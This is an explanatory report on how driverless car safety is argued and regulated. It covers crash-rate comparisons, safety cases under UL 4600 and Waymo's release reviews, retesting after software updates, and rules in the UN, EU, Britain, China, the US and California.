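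Crash records are even harder to compare outside the United States. NHTSA's reporting order covers only American roads, so its database excludes the robotaxis that Baidu runs in Chinese cities. Showing that Baidu's cars are safer than human drivers would require their driverless mileage, a full list of their crashes above a stated threshold and a human benchmark for the same streets. Ride or mileage totals without the crash list would show only how large the service is.

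Even Waymo can't assume that its percentage reductions will hold in a new city. The published comparison covers five of the 15 cities where it was operating in November 2026, and the company plans to expand to London, Munich and Singapore. Its injury-crash rate varies less between the five cities (0.52 to 0.86 per million miles) than the human benchmark does (1.95 to 6.71). In a city where human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, Waymo's average rate of 0.67 would be a reduction of only 33%.

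## How does a safety case turn the evidence into a decision to release?

A company that wants to start a driverless service in a new district has no crash record there, so it must decide whether to release the cars based on test drives, track tests, simulations, audits and perhaps a record from other cities. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision in writing. It starts with the claim that the service is safe enough, splits that claim into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each.

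### A case for one district

Suppose the company wants to run 50 driverless cars around the shopping street at up to 40 km/h, in daylight and light rain. Its top claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk to anyone in the district under those conditions. The rest of the case could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Faults: no single fault leaves the car unable to stop safely | Hazard analysis, and tests that switch off parts on purpose | Backup parts don't fail together |
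| Intended behaviour: with nothing broken, the car detects people and obeys traffic rules | Track tests and drives with a safety operator | The tests included the people, signs and weather found here |
| Other road users: the car copes with their mistakes | Simulated encounters, some of them repeated on a track | Simulated people behave like the people here |
| Remote assistance: helpers answer correctly and in time | Timed exercises and records from another district | Requests don't all arrive at once |
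| Security: an attacker can't take control | Attacks by hired testers | Suppliers' software has no serious undiscovered flaw |
| Operations: cars leave the depot with clean sensors and the right software | Inspections and drills | Staff follow the procedure on busy nights |

All six sub-claims have to hold, because a car with perfect brakes can still pass a stopped school bus if a remote helper gives the wrong answer. The wording of the top claim also matters, because a car could cause fewer injuries than human drivers and still drive in the negligent ways that Koopman and Widen warn about.

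Simulation matters most for the claim about other road users. Suppose the safety case allows at most one collision per 10 million times that the car follows a cyclist past a parked van. In simulation, the car hits the cyclist once in every 1,000 times that she swings out less than 5 metres ahead. In the traffic model, which the engineers built from recordings in another district, she swings out that close once in every 10,000 passes. Multiplying the two rates gives one collision in 10 million passes, which just meets the limit.

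The engineers can check parts of the one-in-1,000 figure on a track, because it depends on the car's sensors and brakes. The one-in-10,000 figure depends on how people cycle in this district, so no test of the car can confirm it. Unless someone records the second figure as an assumption in the safety case, readers will see only that the car passed in simulation.

### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard lists topics that a safety case must address, including maintenance and the reliability of the hardware and software behind machine learning, but it doesn't prescribe a design for the car or a maximum crash rate. Philip Koopman, who led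 the drafting, described it to Underwriters Laboratories as "a set of requirements and safety lessons learned".

A long list of topics is useful mainly because people forget things. A company that had left the depot out of its safety case would have to add it or explain why it didn't matter. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats UL 4600 as a complement to ISO's specification for automated driving.

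UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment, in which someone who didn't build the case checks its reasoning and evidence. A good assessor would ask where the one-in-10,000 figure came from. But the assessor doesn't know how local people cycle either, so the company also needs a way to learn this after release.

Safety performance indicators serve this purpose. Each is a measurement tied to a claim or assumption, with a limit that shows when the claim or assumption no longer holds. In the example, the cars can count how often cyclists swing out less than 5 metres ahead. If the assumption is right, 50,000 encounters should include about five such cases. If the cars record 14, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because chance alone would produce 14 or more less than once in a thousand times. The collision rate is then probably nearly three times its limit. The company has learned this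 without waiting for a crash, which at that rate would happen on average once in about 3.6 million encounters.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats an indicator that crosses its limit as a signal to update the safety argument before the risk becomes unreasonable. This works well for gradual changes but much less well for sudden ones. For example, the average wait for remote assistance could have looked excellent for months before San Francisco's power cut. Indicators also miss problems that nobody thought to measure.

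### How Waymo decides

Waymo first described its release decisions in detail in October 2020, when its cars had driven 74,000 miles without a driver. It required a new decision for any software upgrade, major hardware change or significant expansion of the operating conditions, and for removing the safety operator. It set performance criteria beforehand, reviewed the results of each test method and used expert judgment to combine them. New services started small and grew as the cars performed as expected.

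*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo turned this process into a safety case. For each test method, the case has to support two claims: that the pass criterion is reasonable, and that the method gives credible evidence that the car meets it. Justifying the criterion separately makes sense because a car can easily meet one that is too weak. For the comparison with NIEON, Waymo must therefore justify both the choice of an attentive human as the benchmark and the simulation that produces the result.

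Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a release. They fall roughly into three groups:

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineering | Hazard analysis; cybersecurity; tests against written requirements |
| Driving | Avoiding crashes that others start; predicted crash rate; blocking traffic; traffic rules; behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists; situations likely to cause severe injuries |
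| Finding and fixing problems | Bugs, judged by the worst plausible harm; unresolved risks; monitoring of cars in service |

At Waymo, the specialist in charge of each method reports the results, a committee of senior leaders recommends a decision, and the safety board makes it. Waymo does not rank the criteria or combine them with a formula. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine such different sources of harm into one reliable number. A single event can still block a release, and they say this has happened.

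The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, install the new version on a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's mileage and divide those miles among cities according to how well Waymo knows each one.

A gradual rollout limits the harm from a bad release but may not reveal the problem. Suppose Waymo installs a new version on 5% of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. Those cars would drive 200,000 miles in the first week and normally have about 0.13 injury crashes. If the new version were twice as dangerous, they would have about 0.27. Either way, there would probably be no injury crash to investigate. A fault that led to one citation every 1.4 million miles, as the school bus fault did, would have about a 13% chance of producing a citation that week. Waymo's own monitoring could catch violations that the police missed, so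 it is far more useful at this stage than crash or citation counts.

The school bus fault is also a warning that the right criteria can still let a fault through if the tests behind them are inadequate. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (June 2025) says that the company applies the same analysis before it deploys any safety-relevant software update. The August 2025 release that led cars to drive past stopped school buses therefore presumably went through a review that covered traffic rules, but the tests were not good enough to catch the fault.

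Waymo (2025) announced in November that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. For the safety case, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims and finding evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. The auditors found that the programme met an international standard and an industry consortium's guidance. For remote assistance, they reviewed training and spent several days observing the work.

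These audits are good evidence that Waymo follows a recognised process, but much weaker evidence that its cars meet their safety targets, because the published description covers only policies and practices. Two months after the announcement, the remote agent in Michigan wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. One mistake by an agent doesn't discredit the audit, but a safety case needs their error rate, which a review of their training doesn't provide.

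### A developer that adds up the risk

BMW used a more numerical method for its Level 3 system. According to Werling and colleagues, its engineers listed hazardous situations, collected data on how the system's parts performed in them, and estimated the uncertainty in those data. They then ran simulations with randomly drawn values to calculate the remaining risk, and varied the inputs to find which ones affected that risk most.

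BMW and Waymo use different methods largely because their cars drive in different settings. BMW's system drives only in motorway traffic jams, with a person in the driving seat, so its engineers could work with a fairly short list of situations. Waymo's cars must handle cyclists, double-parked vans and police officers directing traffic. A calculated total is easier to challenge than a board's judgment, because an outsider can pick out the most important input and ask for the evidence. On a shopping street, though, the total would leave out any danger that nobody had listed. A board can consider a worry that doesn't fit the formula, but its members can also persuade themselves to accept a bad result.

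Other developers have published less detailed accounts. Favarò and colleagues point to the truck developer Aurora, which has shared the structure and topics of its safety case, and to Gatik, which has announced a framework for assessing its own. Outsiders can check an outline like Aurora's for missing topics, but they can't judge the quality of the evidence from it.

### What to test again after a change

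A safety case applies to a particular version of the software in a particular vehicle and place. Repeating every test after every update would be too slow, so engineers trace which claims the update could affect. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes reopening those claims and producing new evidence for them. Software can rerun the quick checks, while people review the complex or high-impact claims.

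For the service on the shopping street, this could mean:

| Change | Sub-claims to reopen | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New software for predicting cyclists | Intended behaviour, other road users | Encounters with cyclists, and any situation in which the car waits for someone, including school buses |
| New vehicle | Nearly all | Faults, detection, braking and the simulator's model of the car |
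| Neighbouring district | Intended behaviour, other road users, remote assistance, operations | Local signs and road layouts, how people there behave, and how quickly crews can reach a stopped car |
| 200 cars instead of 50 | Remote assistance, operations | A simulated power cut that affects the whole fleet |

Finding every affected claim is the hard part. In the school bus fault, a change to the car's predictions disrupted a separate feature. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which includes a case study of the British company Wayve, says that a full case can contain more than 150 smaller cases. Tracing is even harder with Wayve's end-to-end learned model, because retraining it to handle cyclists better could also change how it handles buses.

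Waymo's recent expansions show how it handles some of these changes. When it began driverless operations in Miami in November 2025, Waymo (2025) said that in each new city it compares the system's driving with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and refines the system if necessary. The baseline is less helpful for anything that the earlier cities didn't have. In July, Waymo (2026) reported that it was testing its sixth-generation system in Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars with a specialist aboard. It had announced the start of driverless operations with that generation in February, but still had to validate the system in the new car.

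A company can also return to the previous stage when a claim fails. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that when Waymo suspended driverless freeway trips in November 2026, it continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests supporting each update with a comparison between the new version and the previous one. This saves a lot of work, but small declines in safety can add up. If a company accepts any version that is no more than 5% worse than the last, ten updates could make the car 63% worse even though every version passed. The company therefore also needs a fixed benchmark. Waymo's criterion for predicted crashes uses both kinds of comparison, with earlier releases and with human drivers.

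### Arguments written to reach "yes"

By the time a company writes its safety case, it has usually spent heavily on the car and wants to launch. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias because their writers look for evidence that supports the conclusion they need. She has also criticised the tree diagrams in many cases, which make each claim appear independent of the others.

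Waymo took this criticism seriously. Its case has a column for the limitations of each argument and another for counterarguments, where the writers must explain why they rejected the alternatives. In a 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues say that the case's writers were independent of the people who developed the test methods, and that another internal reviewer checked it for bias. They also concede that a well-made argument doesn't imply a good driving system.

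These are real safeguards, but everyone involved worked for Waymo. A company could go further by paying an outside team to write the case that the car isn't ready. It could also publish how many proposed releases its board has rejected or delayed. Waymo says it has blocked deployments but gives no number, so outsiders can't tell how often its review stops a release.

### Checks that share an error

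Waymo uses several overlapping test methods to compensate for the limits of each. Like agreement between two simulators, this overlap helps much less if the methods share a mistake, such as an unrealistic model of cyclists.

Some of Waymo's twelve criteria are probably not independent of each other. The collision avoidance tests and the predicted crash rate both rely partly on simulation, so an error in how the simulator represents the car could affect both. The review of behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists uses events from all the other criteria, so it can reveal patterns in them but is not a fully separate source of evidence. A safety case that counted these as three independent successes would overstate its strength.

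Waymo also uses data from real roads, including driverless miles by earlier versions whose behavior is still relevant. Errors in a traffic model don't affect this data. But those miles are least informative about what is new in the latest release, where the company also relies most on simulation. For each important claim, a safety case could list the models that the evidence depends on and include at least one test that uses none of them. For a claim about cyclists, that test could be a few days of filming how people ride past parked vans in the district.

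### Who can read the case?

Waymo has published its methods and criteria, but not the safety case itself or the full set of targets that a release must meet. Developers usually show complete safety cases only to regulators, because these cases contain sensitive business information. In the 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators should first settle which measurements to use and then agree on minimum benchmarks. That order is reasonable for writing a common standard, but it doesn't prevent a company from disclosing the targets it already uses.

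Consumer Reports supports safety cases in principle, because they make a company justify its claims before deployment and keep them up to date. But it warns that without independent evaluation they could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its car is safe enough. It wants the regulator to direct the evaluation, or to require one by independent experts. In 2021, Waymo proposed that American manufacturers certify their own safety cases as a first step.

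Self-certification is quicker, and few outsiders know a driving system as well as its builders. But an outside assessor can notice that a figure for cyclists came from a different district without understanding every line of code. An assessor the regulator chooses would also have less reason to please the company than one the company hires.

Companies could also publish much of the safety case, including the main claims, the assumptions behind them and the limits on each safety performance indicator, without revealing much about their software to competitors. If the company on the shopping street published its one-in-10,000 figure, a local cycling group could check it by counting beside a parked van.

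## What do regulators ask for before and after approval?

Suppose the company with 50 driverless cars for the shopping street has finished its safety case and wants to carry passengers. In the European Union, a government authority must first approve the driving system. In the United States, the company certifies its own vehicles, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts after something goes wrong.

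| Place | Who must agree before the service starts | Evidence about how the car drives | Main powers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A national approval authority for the vehicle, and national or local authorities for the service | The manufacturer's tests and simulations, which the authority assesses and can add to | In-service reports, withdrawal of approval |
| Britain | The transport minister for the vehicle, and the local taxi licensing authority for a taxi-like service | Not yet final | Investigations, fines, withdrawal of authorisation |
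| China | National authorities for the vehicle, and the city for the streets | National technical requirements and staged local trials | Suspension of permits |
| United States (federal) | Nobody, if the car has ordinary controls | None | Crash reports, investigations, recalls |
| California | Two state agencies | Test miles and the company's own documents | Restriction or suspension of permits |

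### Two UN rules with the same technical core

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two rules for cars at Level 3 and above. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. These members recognise one another's approvals, so a company could have its cars approved in one country and sell them in another without a second approval (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada, and it becomes binding in a country only when that country writes it into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member should start that process, but a member that decides against it need only notify the UN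 in writing and say why.

Regulation 185 will take longer to enter into force than the roughly one month that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported for the new rules. Under the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30, members have six months to object, and the regulation enters into force at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. As of December 2026, no car can have an approval under it. Individual members can also give notice that they won't apply the regulation from the date it enters into force.

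Under either rule, the company would need a safety management system, a set of established procedures for finding and controlling risks at every stage from the car's design to its retirement. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an American law firm's account of the draft, says internal and external auditors would check the system periodically. The company would also submit its safety case, with evidence from simulation, a test track and real roads.

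The driving requirements are mostly in words rather than numbers. Under the draft, for example, the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", which doesn't specify how fast the car may pass the double-parked van. If the car hit someone who stepped out, the company could argue that the pedestrian had caused the collision. The authority could appeal to the general standard of a competent and careful driver but would have no numerical limit to cite.

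The manufacturer runs the simulations, and the authority judges whether they are credible. Sidley notes that the authority may also ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. Under a June 10 amendment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the detailed provisions on confirmatory track tests apply when such testing is "conducted or required". This wording seems to let a country approve a car without track tests.

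Even with track tests, an authority that didn't collect its own traffic data would still rely on the manufacturer's model of how people behave on a shopping street.

Regulators may come to rely on simulation more widely. UN experts are discussing virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones in other vehicle rules, and one proposal uses Regulation 185 as a model. GlobalAutoRegs lists open questions, including what qualifications authorities would need and how to set safety margins for uncertain results.

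Under mutual recognition, a country that accepts an approval from abroad relies on the assessment of the authority that granted it. In January, Switzerland's representative asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities also covered those that receive an approval from abroad. Britain's representative answered that they covered only those that grant one, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This means that not every country has to hire its own simulation experts, but a weak assessment in one country could put cars on the streets of many others.

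### What the UN rules require after release

Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where the rules require it, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents, unauthorised modifications and driving outside the operational design domain (ODD) among the reportable events. If a car makes an emergency stop and narrowly misses a cyclist, the authority could therefore learn about it even though nobody was hurt.

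Each car must also carry a data recorder. The June amendment to the global regulation requires the recorder to save images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. These images should usually show whether the car stopped, but they could miss a later mistake by a remote helper.

Several of the failures on American streets fall into areas that the UN experts have yet to finish. A second phase of work is due to produce draft amendments by January 2029. Documents that GlobalAutoRegs catalogued in autumn 2026 show what is on the table:

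- Britain suggested possible new requirements for what a car does when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive, as happened in San Francisco's power cut.
- Japan wants to examine end-to-end systems, because it is hard to see why they made a decision or to reproduce it after an accident.
- Another British paper found requirements in Regulation 185 with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement.

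The European Commission has also proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The official guidance on interpreting both rules is not final either. The UN forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) reports that OICA, the carmakers' international association, welcomed the draft rules because they connect countries that approve cars with those that let manufacturers certify them. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, was more cautious. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA's advocacy director called the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" and said that the true test would come from operating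 experience. That view is fair, because the rules leave so much to the manufacturer's own argument.

### The European cap on numbers

The EU has had approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022, so a manufacturer can apply there without waiting for UN Regulation 185. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the EU is expected to add the UN regulation to its approval system soon after adoption. Until then, a national authority assesses the car under the 2022 rules and relies heavily on the manufacturer's own simulations.

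The EU also limits the number of driverless vehicles. It has allowed them under a scheme for small production runs, which permits at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year. Registrations for a fleet of 3,871 vehicles of one type, the number in Waymo's June recall, would have to be spread over at least three years.

In March 2026, the European Commission made it possible to approve unlimited numbers of self-driving cars, but only for automated valet parking. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h in parking areas and must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in their path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. The tests include placing an object just behind a curve and at the bottom of a ramp. The object is the size of the smallest road user the car can detect.

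A car can avoid every such collision by driving slowly enough for the space it can see. On the shopping street, driving this way could slow it almost to a standstill beside each parked van. The Commission has therefore lifted the cap where it could write a short list of demanding tests, and kept it where the evidence depends more on the manufacturer's judgement. This sensibly limits the damage from a mistaken approval, but it also limits how quickly a good system can replace human driving.

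EU approval covers the vehicle but not a taxi service that uses it. Member states can still decide where driverless cars may operate and under what conditions, so a taxi company would also need permission to run them on the streets it serves.

### Britain and China add local consent

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport minister authorise self-driving vehicles. A named company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator is responsible for journeys with nobody aboard in charge. A taxi-like service under the Act's passenger permits would also need consent from the local taxi licensing authority.

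The safety principles that will guide authorisation were still a draft in June 2026. They focus on observable behaviour, which reduces the dependence on simulation for situations that testers try, but the minister would still need the manufacturer's evidence for rare events. The Act makes it an offence to withhold safety information or give false safety information. This gives companies a strong reason to disclose simulated failures they know about, but it doesn't address honest mistakes in a traffic model.

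China helped write the UN rules, but the global regulation isn't binding there. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the corresponding national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. The added detail would give officials firmer grounds for failing a car, but it could also encourage companies to design only for the listed tests.

Chinese cities use permits to control access to their streets. They have generally let companies advance in stages, from a safety driver at the wheel to an empty driver's seat, within zones the city chooses. The city would therefore make the decision about the shopping street for the company with 50 cars. This approach can match the evidence to the street, but outsiders need crash and mileage records to judge how well it works.

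### No federal driving test in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and windshield wipers. None of these standards tests how an automated system drives. A company that uses ordinary cars with a steering wheel and pedals can certify them without showing NHTSA a safety case, track tests or simulation results.

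A proposed change to the braking standard shows how narrow the federal check is. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that on June 26 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal or hand control in cars that no human will ever drive. The car would still have to stop within the required distance. NHTSA calls whether it brakes at the right moment "an independent question", so a car could meet the standard and still fail to brake for a pedestrian.

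A company currently needs an exemption before it can charge for rides in cars without manual controls. To grant one, NHTSA generally has to find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets the standards. Zoox applied in September 2025, and the agency had received more than a hundred comments by April 2026. Industry and disability groups were mostly in favour, while organised labour was critical. According to Covington, NHTSA had not decided by the middle of 2026.

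In June, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for checking automated vehicles in advance. Industry had shown little interest in joining, and safety advocates considered the programme too weak because it was voluntary. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new guidance, which will also be voluntary and may cover safety cases and remote assistance.

Binding rules may follow. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is developing safety requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road. NHTSA has said it wants objective, repeatable tests.

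American law largely determines the choice between fixed tests and safety cases. Federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the UN text into its regulations. The advantage of a fixed test is that two assessors should reach the same verdict. But it can cover only situations that somebody has written down, while a safety case can address others if the assessor is skilled enough to notice what is missing.

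Congress is considering a broader change. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would direct NHTSA to write rules for automated vehicles and let developers remove manual controls. It also aims to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework, which would give companies a single set of rules. But if Congress removed state powers before NHTSA finished its rules, there could be a period with less oversight than now.

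### Investigations and recalls

Although NHTSA doesn't approve driving systems, it can investigate them for defects. A manufacturer that learns of a safety defect must report it and provide a free remedy, which for a robotaxi is usually a software update.

In the case of Avride, a small robotaxi developer, the process worked fairly quickly. NHTSA opened an investigation on May 6, 2026, after reviewing crash reports and video footage. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In some, the car changed lanes into another vehicle's path. On August 20, NHTSA received a recall covering 223 vehicles, and Avride was to update them all by the end of the month.

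The recall came about three and a half months after the investigation began. A good test of lane changes might have found the fault before anyone was hit, but the crashes gave NHTSA evidence that didn't depend on Avride's simulator.

A recall does not mean that NHTSA has tested the repair. Almost a year after Waymo's school bus recall, the agency was investigating whether the update had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

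The agency can also put public pressure on companies. In July, its head told them to quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A warning can cover a problem that no standard mentions, but it doesn't define what would count as a fix.

### What companies must report to NHTSA

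Since 2021, a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. On the shopping street, it would work like this once the company had learned of the event:

| Event | Must the company report it? |
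|---|---|
| The car clips a cyclist and scratches her bicycle, but she is unhurt | Yes, within five days |
| The car stops suddenly, a cyclist swerves and a bus hits her | Yes, within five days, if someone alleges that the stop contributed |
| The car causes $600 of damage to a parked van | Yes, by the 15th of the next month |
| A driver bumps into the stopped robotaxi, causing $600 of damage and no injury | No |
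| The car brakes hard and misses a pedestrian by 10 centimetres | No |
| The car passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone | No |

The 2025 changes to NHTSA's crash reporting rules added a $1,000 damage threshold for some minor crashes, so some bumps now go unreported. They also ended the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes and the monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA estimates that the total reporting burden will fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. The agency says that minor collisions rarely gave it anything to act on. That is plausible for any single bump, but a cluster of them could have shown that a company's cars keep stopping in awkward places.

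The order runs for three years from its issue in April 2025. NHTSA also needs clearance from the White House budget office to collect the reports, and in May 2026 it asked to extend that clearance by three years. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. AAMVA, the association of state motor-vehicle administrators, supported the extension and called the order the main structured source of timely, mandatory incident data.

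Consumer Reports also supported the extension but objected to two loopholes. A company can ask to keep its description of a crash confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was inside its ODD. And a company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it. Ford learned of a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system two weeks after it happened, from a social media post, because its data collection wasn't designed to send crash data.

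NHTSA replied that notice can come from any source, including news reports and lawsuits. This doesn't solve the problem of a company that collects too little data to learn of a crash. That gap matters less for robotaxis because their operators normally monitor every crash. The confidentiality claims are just as important for robotaxis, since even state governments can't see what NHTSA keeps confidential.

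NHTSA also declined to require mileage or independent verification. It describes the order as an early warning system, not a way to compare companies, and says that checking each report first would cause delay. That is a good reason not to check reports first, since they could be verified later. Burden is a weaker reason not to require mileage. NHTSA estimates that the average developer of automated driving systems spends about 166 hours a year on crash reports, and a monthly mileage figure would add little to that.

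Companies that omit required information from crash reports can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million over reports that omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

### California can close one kind of road

To run its service in California, the company would need permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test and then deploy its cars, and from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. It would have to complete 50,000 test miles before driverless testing. Fifty cars would cover that distance in about a week if each drove as much as a Waymo car does.

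Cities cannot veto a state's approval of driverless services. In August 2023, San Francisco officials objected to an expansion of paid driverless rides, citing interference with firefighters. The state commission approved the expansion by three votes to one, and less than two months later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The crash doesn't prove the city right, because its objection concerned a different problem, but the officials had useful evidence from the street that a state agency could set aside.

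The DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits that October, but in 2026 it barred Waymo's cars only from freeways. A limited restriction is easier to impose quickly because it doesn't shut down an entire service over a problem on one type of road. It also puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas cars can keep driving after a federal recall while NHTSA investigates the remedy.

California can also learn about dangerous driving that causes no crash. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. This would cover a car illegally passing a stopped school bus, which federal crash reports miss, if an officer saw it or received a recording.

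NHTSA wants federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. Duplicate crash forms waste time, but Congress could standardise them without taking away states' power to keep self-driving cars off particular roads, such as freeways.

### Would approval in advance have caught the failures?

An approval authority could have asked Cruise to run a test with a dummy under the car, if an assessor had thought of that scenario. American regulators began enforcement only after a pedestrian had been seriously injured.

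The school bus fault is a harder case because a software update introduced it into a fleet already in service. Approval of the original software would have helped only if the update had triggered a new approval. The UN experts' list of unfinished work includes system updates and the thresholds for them. In October, the Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage their AI models, partly to avoid new approvals for model updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

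Requiring approval for every update would have a drawback too. If an authority had needed six weeks to approve Waymo's school bus repair, the faulty software would have stayed on the road longer. An authority could let urgent repairs go ahead and review them afterwards, but it would then depend on the company's validation when the company was most rushed.

Enforcement based on crashes is also weak when a service is small, because there are too few crashes to reveal a bad software update. If 50 vehicles each drove as many miles as Waymo's cars do, they would cover about 2.7 million miles a year and, at Waymo's average rate, have fewer than two injury crashes.

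Near misses could provide earlier warnings. GlobalAutoRegs describes a European Commission study that used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American driving study. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But recognising a crash from the moments around it is easier than predicting which fleet will have more crashes next year. The data also came from human drivers, so the measures still need testing on driverless cars.

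Delaying approval can also cause injuries. If the company's cars were as safe as Waymo's and replaced ordinary driving on similar streets, a one-year delay would lead to about eight more injury crashes. This is a serious argument against slow approval for a company with a long record, but a much weaker one for a newcomer, whose only evidence that its cars are that safe may be its own simulations.

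For that reason, a regulator could limit the first approval to 50 cars and check their near misses and the company's safety performance indicators before allowing 500.
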